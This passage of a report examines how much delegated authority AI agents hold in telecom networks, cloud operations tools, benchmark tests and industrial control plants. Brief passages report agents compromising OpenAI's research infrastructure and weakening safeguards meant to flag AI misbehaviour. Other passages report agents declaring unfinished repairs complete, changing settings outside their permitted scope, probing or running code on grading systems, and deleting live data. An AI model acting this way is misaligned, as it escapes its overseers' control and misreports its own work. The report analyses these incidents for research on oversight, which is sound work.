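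Forecasts for 2030 differ even more. Webb found 85% of operators working towards Level 4 by then, and TM Forum's later figure is 81%, but only 22% of operators in Accenture's study expected to reach it. Operators can more easily say they are working towards Level 4 than that they expect to reach it, and they could meet that aim in one domain. TM Forum's own roadmap is fairly modest. It covers about 20 selected scenarios at Level 4 from 2025 to 2027, and complex work across several domains from 2028 to 2030.

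### What a Level 4 system does alone

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, received the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026 together with Ericsson. The validation covers one service in the fixed wireless network, which brings broadband to homes by radio, and one recurring problem, in which the atmosphere bends radio signals in some weather and makes the service worse.

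According to Telecoms Tech News, NBN Co's staff set the level of service they want, and an AI agent turns that into tasks. The agent monitors performance, predicts when it will drop and works out the cause. It then creates a fix, applies it to the live network, and can reverse it automatically. Nobody approves the individual steps in what Ericsson calls the standard operational flow. The assessors gave the system the highest mark in all eight capability areas, for a score of 4.0.

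This is delegated authority, but it is narrow. The agent manages one service, and its fixes are reversible. Cases outside the standard flow presumably go to people, and Telecoms Tech News advises readers of such claims to ask how often that happens and who is on duty when it does. The agent runs the process if one weather event in fifty needs an engineer, but it is closer to an assistant if half of them do.

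AIS gives its network similar authority to deal with crowds. When a sports event or a traffic jam overloads a mast, the system detects the surge within minutes and changes the antenna settings so that neighbouring masts take some of the load. It does the same when a mast fails, and AIS says this has cut lost traffic by 90%. In the United States, T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said its network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026. Engineers could have approved those in batches, so the number alone is weak evidence that the network acted on its own authority, but it shows why operators want to stop approving each adjustment.

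China Mobile is working on the largest scale. It wants a "lights-out factory", in which each step of a maintenance process finishes automatically and passes its data to the next. It credits Level 4 in its network operations centres with cutting back-office maintenance labour by more than 30% and average repair times by 30%. Its most quoted results, 80% fewer major faults and 3,200 person-years of labour saved, are older. TM Forum repeated them in June 2025, when it described China Mobile as "nearing" Level 4, but the 2024 blueprint lists them beside an overall rating of 3.2 for 2023. The company apparently achieved them while its staff still shared many of the decisions.

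The research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and rates 60% of those in Asia-Pacific as having advanced autonomy. According to Telecoms Tech News, it found no operator that had stopped using human reviewers to handle exceptions.

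## What deployed AI agents are allowed to do

Logs of what agents did and the permission settings of commercial agents are better evidence of how much authority agents have than surveys or telecom operators' accounts. Survey respondents and operators are describing their own systems and have reasons to make them sound advanced. The logs and settings show people supervising most of the work, with experienced users supervising less closely. But most of the logs cover programming, and the companies that publish them also sell the agents.

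### Ten steps at a time

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on agents already serving real users, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. In 68% of cases the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and in 74% the team relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest problem and deliberately limited their agents' autonomy to keep their systems stable. The percentages probably describe the 86 deployments, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points.

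A ten-step limit restricts how long an agent runs, which is only loosely related to its authority. An agent needs about five steps to check Anne's disk, find the largest folder, work out which program is filling it, delete the old logs and confirm that space has returned, but it could delete a customer database in one. Short runs keep an agent from straying far from its instructions, but its permissions still determine how much damage it can do. The 74% figure is similarly ambiguous, because people can judge an agent's work before or after it changes a live system.

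*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which tests leading models on realistic tasks, attributes these limits to models that were not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues instead that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. If the first explanation is right, better models should bring more authority fairly quickly. If Anthropic is right, authority depends on how fast people come to trust agents, and could grow even if the models stopped improving.

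### A million tool calls

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, searching a database or sending an email, made by agents that its customers had built on Claude. Claude classified each call from its context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% looked irreversible.

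Human involvement is a much weaker condition than prior approval. Somebody who sets a task in the morning and reads the result at lunch is involved, even if the agent took every action in between without asking. The 73% is also an upper limit, because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, for instance when the agent was only analysing a message that a person had written. When Anthropic's staff checked a subset by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no involvement. So at least 27% of the calls, about 270,000 in the sample, had no visible human involvement, though customers may have reviewed some of them in systems that Anthropic cannot observe.

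The 0.8% is a share of calls, and the share of jobs that include an irreversible action is probably higher. An agent clearing Anne's disk might read files nine times and delete them once, and that one deletion would make the whole job irreversible. In the sample, 0.8% comes to about 8,000 irreversible actions, though Anthropic could not tell which calls belonged to real work and which to tests.

Anthropic also asked Claude to score the calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores of similar calls. Two of the groups it listed are operations work. Agents that routinely checked system health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while agents that deployed bug fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 and 3.6. In this sample, agents monitored systems largely by themselves but had closer direction when changing them, much as in the upper rows of the table about Anne's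 server. Anthropic chose both groups as examples of high autonomy or high risk, so they are not typical, and it considers the scores useful only for comparing actions with each other.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. No other field had more than a few percent, so the overall averages are a poor guide to agents that manage networks or servers. Programmers can also test an agent's work before anyone depends on it, but an engineer repairing a live database often cannot.

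People were less involved in harder tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring harder tasks. For operations, the number of steps matters more. Restarting a server takes one approval, but repairing an outage across several systems could take dozens when everyone is in a hurry.

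### When users stop approving

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. With full auto-approval, it acts without asking, which gives it authority over whatever the user's account can reach. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

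Agents seem to be gaining authority without any formal decision or discussion within the organisation. Individual users get tired of approving each action, or find the setting that lets the agent act alone, and the effect adds up across many users.

The figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, in which case the rise from 20% to 40% is partly due to which users remained. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time. Its later study of Claude Code doesn't do this. Anthropic sampled about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, which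 is fewer than two per person and too few to trace anyone's habits.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain part of the increase, but concludes that these users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. This fits a programmer at a desk better than an operations agent that responds to an alert at four in the morning, when nobody is there to interrupt it. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which is too late if the first action deletes something.

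Agents also stop by themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of those pauses, 11% were to get approval or confirmation and 12% to request missing passwords or access. In the latter cases, the agent needed something its user had not given it permission to use.

Run length is the most quoted measure. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause of the growth, because the length rose smoothly instead of jumping at each release. It infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give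 them, both from this and from a drop in interventions among its own staff from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the comparison is loose, because METR counts the time a person would need and Anthropic counts the time the agent ran. METR's estimate is also for a success rate of 50%. A programmer can throw away a failed attempt and try again, but an operations manager who expected half of an agent's long repairs to fail would have good reason to keep requiring approval for them. For live systems, reliability therefore remains the stronger explanation, at least for the models of early 2026.

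### What Azure and AWS let their agents do

Commercial operations agents give more direct evidence, because their makers publish what the agents can do by default and how customers can change it. Azure SRE Agent has three layers of control. User roles determine who may give the agent instructions, who may approve its actions and who may change its configuration. The run mode determines whether the agent asks before it acts, and its permissions determine which Azure resources it can reach. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only an Administrator can approve an action in Review mode. An ordinary user can ask for a repair and the agent can draft it, but the repair must wait for an Administrator's approval.

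The permissions come in two levels. A Reader agent can look at resources and analyse measurements, and a Privileged agent can also change them. Run mode and permission level combine in a way that is easy to misread:

| | Reader | Privileged |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Needs an Administrator's authorisation for any change | Proposes a change and waits for approval |
| Autonomous | Still needs an Administrator's authorisation for any change | Changes Azure resources alone |

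Only the last cell gives the agent delegated authority over Azure resources. If an outage triggers an Autonomous agent with Reader permissions, the agent has to ask an Administrator to lend it their credentials for that one operation, and Microsoft says the credentials are not kept. A company could therefore report that it runs an "autonomous" operations agent even though the agent cannot restart a server by itself. With Privileged permissions, the agent's potential scope is very wide because it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow.

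Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, sells a rival agent, AWS Ops Agent, which was called AWS DevOps Agent until late 2026. It started with tighter limits. In July 2026 it could investigate faults and propose repairs, but its test environment blocked any command that would modify a customer's resources, according to *What's new*, AWS's log of changes to the product. On 25 August AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform in the customer's AWS accounts or in connected outside services. Read-only actions are available by default, but customers must enable those that create or change anything.

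Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, a post by a Japanese cloud consultancy, describes the process. The customer first registers a role with the extra permissions and then switches the actions on. An operator must still approve every operation that changes something, each time it runs. The role sets only an upper limit on the agent's permissions. While the agent carries out an approved operation, its temporary permissions cover only that operation. AWS logs each approval and action under the approving operator's name. In June, AWS had created a ready-made set of permissions for this purpose, which AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes as for "operator-approved mutations".

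| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Default for changes to resources | Review in general, but Autonomous for incident response plans and scheduled tasks | Off |
| Who approves | An Administrator | An operator |
| How a customer widens it | Grants Privileged permissions and sets individual triggers to Autonomous | Registers a role with more permissions and enables changes |
| Can it change resources without approval? | Yes, if Privileged and Autonomous | No, in Classmethod's August 2026 test |

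By that test, AWS's agent had almost no delegated authority over its customers' cloud resources, although its capabilities were growing. In November AWS expanded the directed actions the agent can take in some outside services, including GitHub, where companies keep their code, and PagerDuty. It also let customers connect all of an organisation's accounts to the agent at once. According to AWS's *Document history*, on 2 December it added instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it, and reversing its changes. The approval rule stayed the same throughout, so a manager who asked only whether a person still approved the changes would have missed the agent's growing reach.

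A single approval can also cover more changes. If an operator approves a whole stage of a plan that contains eight changes, one click now covers what used to take eight. AWS may be relaxing the rule too. The headline of Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026), from 1 December, suggests that at least some of the company's agents can now do more alone.

### From approving to delegating

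To widen an agent's authority, Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the triggers whose actions they "consistently approve" to Autonomous. Each switch is a small decision about a single trigger, but after a year of them the agent might handle most incidents alone, even if nobody ever decided that it should.

The procedure is weak because it relies on the record of approvals, which shows whether the repairs were right only if the approver was checking them. If an administrator stopped reading the proposals in the first week and approved them all, the agent would have a perfect record by the fourth week. It would then gain authority because its work went unchecked, which is what approval is supposed to prevent.

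Four weeks is also a short trial for anything that happens rarely. If a repair goes wrong one time in twenty and is needed once a week, the chance that all four repairs in the trial succeed is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Even with twenty repairs, the chance that they all succeed is 36%. A company could make the trial safer by setting a minimum number of checked repairs for each trigger and by starting with actions it can reverse.

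Microsoft's advice doesn't show how many customers follow it. Microsoft could count the share of triggers set to Autonomous each month, which would directly test whether authority is growing in this way. The Claude Code figures are the nearest substitute, but they come from individuals at their own computers. If anything, the surveys by Riverbed and VentureBeat found companies becoming more cautious during 2026, though both are weak evidence of a trend. Individual users may be relaxing approval requirements while their employers tighten the rules for production systems.

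### How OpenAI uses its own agents

OpenAI relies on agents more heavily than most companies, so its records may show where others are heading. Its coding agent, Codex, accounts for 99.8% of the tokens (units of text) that models produce within the company each week, according to OpenAI. That figure doesn't show what the agents are allowed to change. The Next Web, a technology news site, noted that no independent party had verified OpenAI's usage figures and that OpenAI's study did not address whether the company encourages staff to use Codex.

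In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of agent work per person in an eight-hour day. Nobody can carefully approve every step of 25 hours of work in eight hours, so people must mostly be checking results and responding to problems. They still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

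OpenAI's agents have become good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems. An agent can take over part of a support engineer's job, such as explaining error messages, without having any control over the systems involved.

OpenAI published a second report in November that estimated how often agents finish a job without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October they succeeded an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users. Training runs are long, expensive computations, but an agent can monitor them with read access alone. Mistakes in serving code can affect customers. The agents therefore did better at the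 job that needs less authority, although the gap may simply mean that writing serving code is harder.

The share of longer tasks that agents completed without help also rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Choosing more of the work that agents do well would raise the rate even with the same models. The 79% success rate on monitoring jobs means that about one in five failed or needed a person, and a company that reviewed only the problems its agent reported would miss any that the agent had failed to notice.

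OpenAI has also had to take authority back from its agents. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Revoking the agents' access sharply reduced one kind of training while teams rebuilt the way they worked. In an incident report on 20 October, which EconoTimes also describes, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. This was close to the last arrangement on Anne's server, in which an AI changes its own limits.

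## Tests of AI agents on operations tasks

The logs and settings of deployed agents show how much people let them do, but not how often they would be right if nobody checked them. To estimate that, researchers deliberately break a test system and have an agent repair it. The best agents now pass most of the early tests of this kind. Newer tests also check whether the repair lasts and whether it damaged anything else, and even the strongest models fail many of them.

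### How a test works

Most tests run on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across a group of machines and restarts any that crash. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, describe a typical setup (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large online services running). It has four parts:

- a live system, such as a demonstration web shop, with simulated customers
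- an injected fault, such as a wrong network port or a disk that returns errors
- tools that let the agent read measurements and logs, and run commands that change the system
- two checks, one on the agent's diagnosis and one on whether the service has recovered.

The researchers can also add noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault.

SREGym builds on two earlier live tests, AIOpsLab from Microsoft Research and ITBench from IBM. AIOpsLab covers detecting, locating, explaining and repairing faults, according to *RIVA* (2026). A third early test, OpenRCA, has no live system for an agent to repair. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes it as 335 real failure cases with 68 gigabytes of recorded logs and measurements, from which an agent can name a cause.

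Early tests used weak checks on repairs. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and that ITBench passes it if the alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts programs can clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the fault.

### One fault from start to finish

In one SREGym problem, the researchers start a demonstration shop and remove one setting from its frontend, the program that serves customers. The frontend then cannot send requests to the other programs.

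1. The agent investigates. Across SREGym's problems, agents run about 19 to 28 read-only commands on average before they change anything.
2. The agent submits a written diagnosis. An AI model marks it with nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and what it affects. Seven yeses are enough to pass.
3. The agent changes the system and declares that it has finished.
4. Software checks whether the fault has gone and the shop works again.

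Clark and colleagues gave this problem to Stratus, a specialised operations agent, and to Claude Code. Neither agent checked the frontend in any run. Stratus attributed the fault to another program's low memory limit, while Claude Code attributed it to the software that records requests. An agent that attributes the fault to the memory limit then raises it, which changes the live system without fixing the fault.

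Clark and colleagues found that all their agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, so noise lowered every agent's rate of correct diagnoses, by about ten points for most. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports the same habit on OpenRCA, where the agent often skipped files and chose the first anomaly it detected. Prior approval might not catch this mistake, because a request to raise a low memory limit looks sensible.

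### Which tests are worn out

The first scores were very low. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reports that agents resolved 11.4% of its SRE scenarios, and *Beyond Microservices* gives about 11% for the best model on OpenRCA. By May 2026, without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 could repair 83% of the problems that SREGym took from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Those two tests now reveal little about how well strong models repair a single, simple fault.

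Models are even closer to the maximum score on tests of knowledge. Rootly, which is building its own operations agent, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.7% on SRE-skills-bench, where models interpret infrastructure code and cloud settings but don't repair anything. The previous version of Opus scored 94.6%.

*ITBench-AA* (2026), from IBM and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a harder successor to ITBench that tests diagnosis on 59 recorded incidents. An agent gets no credit for an incident if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of the causes it named that are correct, so naming one true cause and one false one earns 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May. Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra is not in the top three.

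Other recent tests make repair harder:

- Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, restart repaired systems to see whether the fix survives, and check whether the agent cleaned up after itself.
- Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, inject around sixty overlapping faults in an hour.
- Fu and colleagues keep customer traffic running after the repair, then restart the service or trigger the fault again. They also fail any repair that changes something outside the task's permitted scope.

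| Test | Agent's job | Best score | Worn out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab and ITBench | Repair one fault | 83% on the problems reused in SREGym | Largely |
| SRE-skills-bench | Answer knowledge questions | 94.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Yes |
| OpenRCA | Diagnose from records | About 11% at first | Unclear |
| ITBench-AA | Diagnose from records | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | No |
| SREGym | Diagnose and repair | 60.7% for both together (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Only its older problems |
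| InfraBench | Repair, persist, clean up | 77.8% perfect attempts (Claude Fable 5) | Partly |
| SRE-Marathon | Handle overlapping faults | 41.3 out of 100 (Kimi K2.5) | No |
| Incident-Arena | Repair safely and durably | 59% (GPT-6 Astra) | No |

The scores are not comparable. Most of these tests over-represent difficult faults, so an agent that passes 59% of Incident-Arena would probably do better on an ordinary week's alerts.

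### Finding the fault and fixing it

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong repair. In SREGym, agents with a correct diagnosis repaired the system 68% to 89% of the time. When the diagnosis was wrong, they succeeded 22% to 62% of the time, by applying a familiar remedy or trying again when the failure persisted.

The gap between diagnosis and recovery is larger for some faults. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), five models named the right service in 88% to 100% of cases involving DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, but never proposed a valid recovery for them. Across the whole study, 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action, according to Fu and colleagues.

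In SRE-Marathon, agents repaired very few faults. The agent with the highest score linked alerts to 77.5% of the faults and located 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. The highest repair rate was 2.4%, achieved by a set of fixed rules with no AI model, which also came second overall. Tian and colleagues designed this as a stress test, with about six faults active at once, each lasting only four to twelve minutes, and less than two minutes for agents to work each time they were called. They did not use the strongest models. Even so, four of the agents running on Kimi K2.5 did worse than doing nothing, with 24% to 50% more slow or failed traffic. The same four agents improved the service when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

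Diagnosis scores are therefore useful to a company that wants an agent to propose fixes, like the AI that suggests which of Anne's logs to delete, but they are weak evidence that the agent should be allowed to make the fixes itself.

### Repeated runs and side effects

Incident-Arena gives the newest scores for current models. Fu and colleagues ran ten models on 20 tasks, with three attempts at every available level of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its 300 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. Extra reasoning helped little. For the eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

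Fu and colleagues also estimate that GPT-6 Astra would pass all of three attempts at the same task 41% of the time, and all of five attempts 33% of the time. If all tasks were equally hard for it, it would pass three in a row only 21% of the time (0.59³). The estimate is higher because the model passed every attempt at three tasks and none at four others. On one of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra always failed, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15 attempts. A company could therefore reasonably let a model handle some kinds of fault and not others, but it couldn't choose them from the average score.

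InfraBench shows a similar gap between average and dependable performance. Claude Fable 5 averaged 89.2% with partial credit but earned a perfect score in only 28 of 36 attempts. Across all models, agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of checks on whether the fix lasted, and 38.9% of cleanup checks, though the cleanup checks came from only two tasks.

Agents also struggle to tell when they have finished. In Incident-Arena, they carried out every step of the correct repair in 55% of attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent spoiled the repair with a further change. On tasks with several faults, agents fixed only some of the faults in 595 attempts and declared 549 of those attempts complete. This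 is a serious weakness for review by exception, because nobody would look at a case that the agent had reported as solved.

In 448 of the 3,000 attempts (15%), the agent failed and had changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. More than half of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. In an earlier version of the test, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the machine that graded it, after Fu and colleagues had left out some of the submission requirements.

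Vague instructions make such overreach more likely. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, from fully explicit to very vague, and turned off approval prompts. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than intended in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. They were hardly more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would affect shared or production systems.

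Few tests include people for comparison. Fu and colleagues cite one, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in live databases and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

### A thousand incidents a month

Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a month, and an agent takes one action on each without approval. If it is right 95% of the time, it takes 50 wrong actions a month. Most of these may be harmless, such as restarting a healthy program. If one wrong action in 50 is destructive, the company suffers one destructive action every month:

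1,000 incidents × 5% wrong × 2% of those destructive = 1 a month

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a month and one in 50 of its wrong actions is destructive, an agent that is right 95% of the time does something destructive about once a month. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time does so about once in 50 months, or roughly every four years. The first agent takes destructive actions fifty times as often, even though the two are only 4.9 points apart on a leaderboard.

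The score also leaves out how bad the mistakes are. If a third agent were right 99% of the time but half its mistakes were destructive, it would make five destructive mistakes a month (1,000 × 1% × 50%), which is worse than the agent that scored 95%.

There is very little evidence on what share of mistakes is destructive. Gao and colleagues had an AI model review the 16,511 commands in 515 InfraBench attempts, and it flagged 27. Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the grading system, three were destructive, including the deletion of live database copies, and two switched off a security protection across a group of machines. The three destructive commands came from two or three attempts, or four to six per 1,000 attempts, compared with one per 1,000 in the example above. The review may have missed others. But the agents had unrestricted access to the machines, several of the models were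 weak, and the tasks were harder than most daily incidents, so the rate in a company could be much lower.

To be 95% confident that an agent is right at least 99.9% of the time, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a mistake. Most models had 300 attempts at Incident-Arena. At GPT-6 Astra's average cost there of $3.28 an attempt, 3,000 would cost about $10,000 in model fees. Showing directly that destructive actions happen less than once in 50,000 incidents, the rate in the four-year example, would take about 150,000 attempts and cost half a million dollars. A large vendor could afford that, but the result would apply only to incidents that resemble the tests.

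A company can reduce the danger more cheaply by limiting permissions, for instance by requiring approval for deletions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends giving an agent more authority only when tests at the new level show that systems recover and side effects are acceptable. By that standard, good results from an agent that only proposes repairs would not justify letting it carry them out.

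### What test systems leave out

Researchers build test systems from published files and know which fault they injected. Companies often have undocumented dependencies, such as a monthly payroll job that reads from a server listed as unused. An agent that shut down that server would pass every check until the payroll job next ran.

One InfraBench task is based on a real incident at a university computing centre. Staff had rebuilt a server, and its new identity did not match the one in a shared registry. The mismatch blocked users' traffic. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without comparing the identities. Others corrected the mismatch but made another server unreachable. Only one of the 54 attempts cleared the final marker showing that the incident was still open.

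Rare failures are also hard to test, because researchers have to think of them first. SREGym includes 13 problems of kinds that the older tests lacked. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 28% of these, compared with 61% of the older problems. When a disk began returning errors, the agents blamed the application or its users, and none of the nine runs in quiet conditions identified the hardware as the cause. Agents also missed the full cause of failures in which a brief overload leaves a system stuck retrying its own requests. Failures like these can be the most costly, and an agent may have no track record on them when it first encounters one.

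Test systems are small. The largest application in Incident-Arena has 45 services and runs on a single rented server, so a bad command can harm only that server. The same command on a large cloud could reach thousands of machines before anyone noticed. Most tests also start each attempt with a fresh system, so leftover files and forgotten settings don't build up from one attempt to the next. In a company, an agent that handled 1,000 incidents a month and rarely cleaned up would, after a year, be working in a system full of its own leftover files and settings.

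## Trials of autonomous control in plants and data centres

Researchers can reset a test system after a bad repair, but a chemical plant has to keep running safely. Even so, a few companies have let AI control live industrial equipment without a person approving each action, in one case for more than four years. In the best-documented cases, the AI controls a single process within limits that engineers set, and operators or older automation can take over.

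### Layers of control

A distillation column is a tall tower that separates a mixture by heating it, so that the liquid with the lower boiling point evaporates first. The liquid at the bottom of the tower has to stay at roughly the right level. Four layers of control help to keep it there:

- Feedback loops adjust individual valves, usually every few seconds or faster.
- Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and gives the feedback loops new targets.
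- Operators watch the process from a control room, respond to alarms, and set targets or valves by hand where the automation can't cope.
- A separate safety system shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous.

Most feedback loops use PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative, which the engineer Nicolas Minorsky proposed in 1922. The controller compares the measured level with the target and calculates a valve setting from the difference, called the error:

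valve setting = (A × current error) + (B × sum of past errors) + (C × rate at which the error is changing)

The first term responds to a level that is too low now, the second to one that has been slightly low for an hour, and the third to one that is falling fast. Engineers tune the constants A, B and C for each loop. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, explains that PID control works poorly when the weather and the raw material change at the same time or when the target changes often. APC works better, but it handles sudden vaporisation and large changes in the raw material poorly.

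The safety layer is separate from the controller. Interlocks prevent equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold, and emergency systems close valves or cut power when a reading passes a fixed limit, whatever commands the controller or the operator is sending. ACHEMA's *From control loop to learning system*, a report from a process industry trade fair, stresses that the safety standard IEC 61511 still requires this layer in an autonomous plant.

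According to Yokogawa, AI can enter this structure in three places. It can suggest targets to operators, enter targets into the existing loops itself, or set the valves directly. Only the last two involve delegated authority. Plants already delegate authority to PID loops, each of which moves its valve thousands of times a day without human approval. But engineers write the PID formula, whereas an AI controller learns its own rule for moving the valve.

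### Thirty-five days at Yokkaichi

The longest-running example is a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. Rain, snow and temperature changes disturbed the column so much that neither PID control nor advanced process control could manage part of it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. Their aim was to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so that the column needed less steam.

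Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a controller that uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results, and learns which actions score highest. If the score rewarded only steam savings, the software could learn to give the column too little heat and ruin the product.

The companies introduced the controller in four steps:

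1. They built a simulator of the plant and trained the AI on it.
2. They checked the AI's choices against past and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with them. If they couldn't explain the AI's behaviour, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. They let the AI set the valves itself.

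On Anne's server, the third step would be for the AI to propose a fix and Anne to type the commands. ENEOS then let the AI act alone, skipping the stage in which it would make changes after approval.

The six-month review was much more demanding than the two to four weeks of review that Microsoft recommends for its operations agent. If the AI made a suggestion every 15 minutes, operators saw about 17,500 suggestions. Consecutive suggestions were probably very similar, so they are weaker evidence of reliability than 17,500 unrelated repairs would be, but operators could look for mistakes across half a year of changing weather.

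The AI then ran its part of the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators working at their old pace would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Control Global reports that nobody had to take over and that all the product met its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after nearly a year of testing, and that it had worked across a 40°C range in outside temperature and used 40% less steam than manual control. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that a Yokogawa consultant later said the system was still running, and Control Global reports more than four years of routine use.

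All these results come from the two companies, and both benefit from good ones. The 40% saving applies only to the steam that operators used to need to hold the level, not to the whole plant. ACHEMA attributes the figure to the 35-day trial, although Yokogawa announced it after the longer test. The AI trained on the simulator, so it never had to experiment on a working column, although ACHEMA writes that it learned directly from operational data.

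Yokogawa's accounts of how the controller handled changes to the plant also differ. In 2023 it announced that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that started work in April 2022, after scheduled maintenance. The two accounts could refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the AI has run without trouble since then partly because engineers revised it.

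Fixed rules restrict the settings the controller may choose, the plant's alarms and interlocks still work, and operators can switch the controller off. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said the AI "was never the only safety barrier."

The longer the AI works well, the harder it may be for the plant to fall back on running without it. Conventional automation couldn't manage this part of the column before the AI arrived, so if the AI is switched off, operators must presumably go back to adjusting the valves by hand every 15 minutes. After four years, some of them will have had little practice, and newer staff may never have done it. ENEOS adopted the AI partly because experienced staff were retiring.

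### Google's cooling system

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators carried out the recommendations they approved. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which controls the cooling directly.

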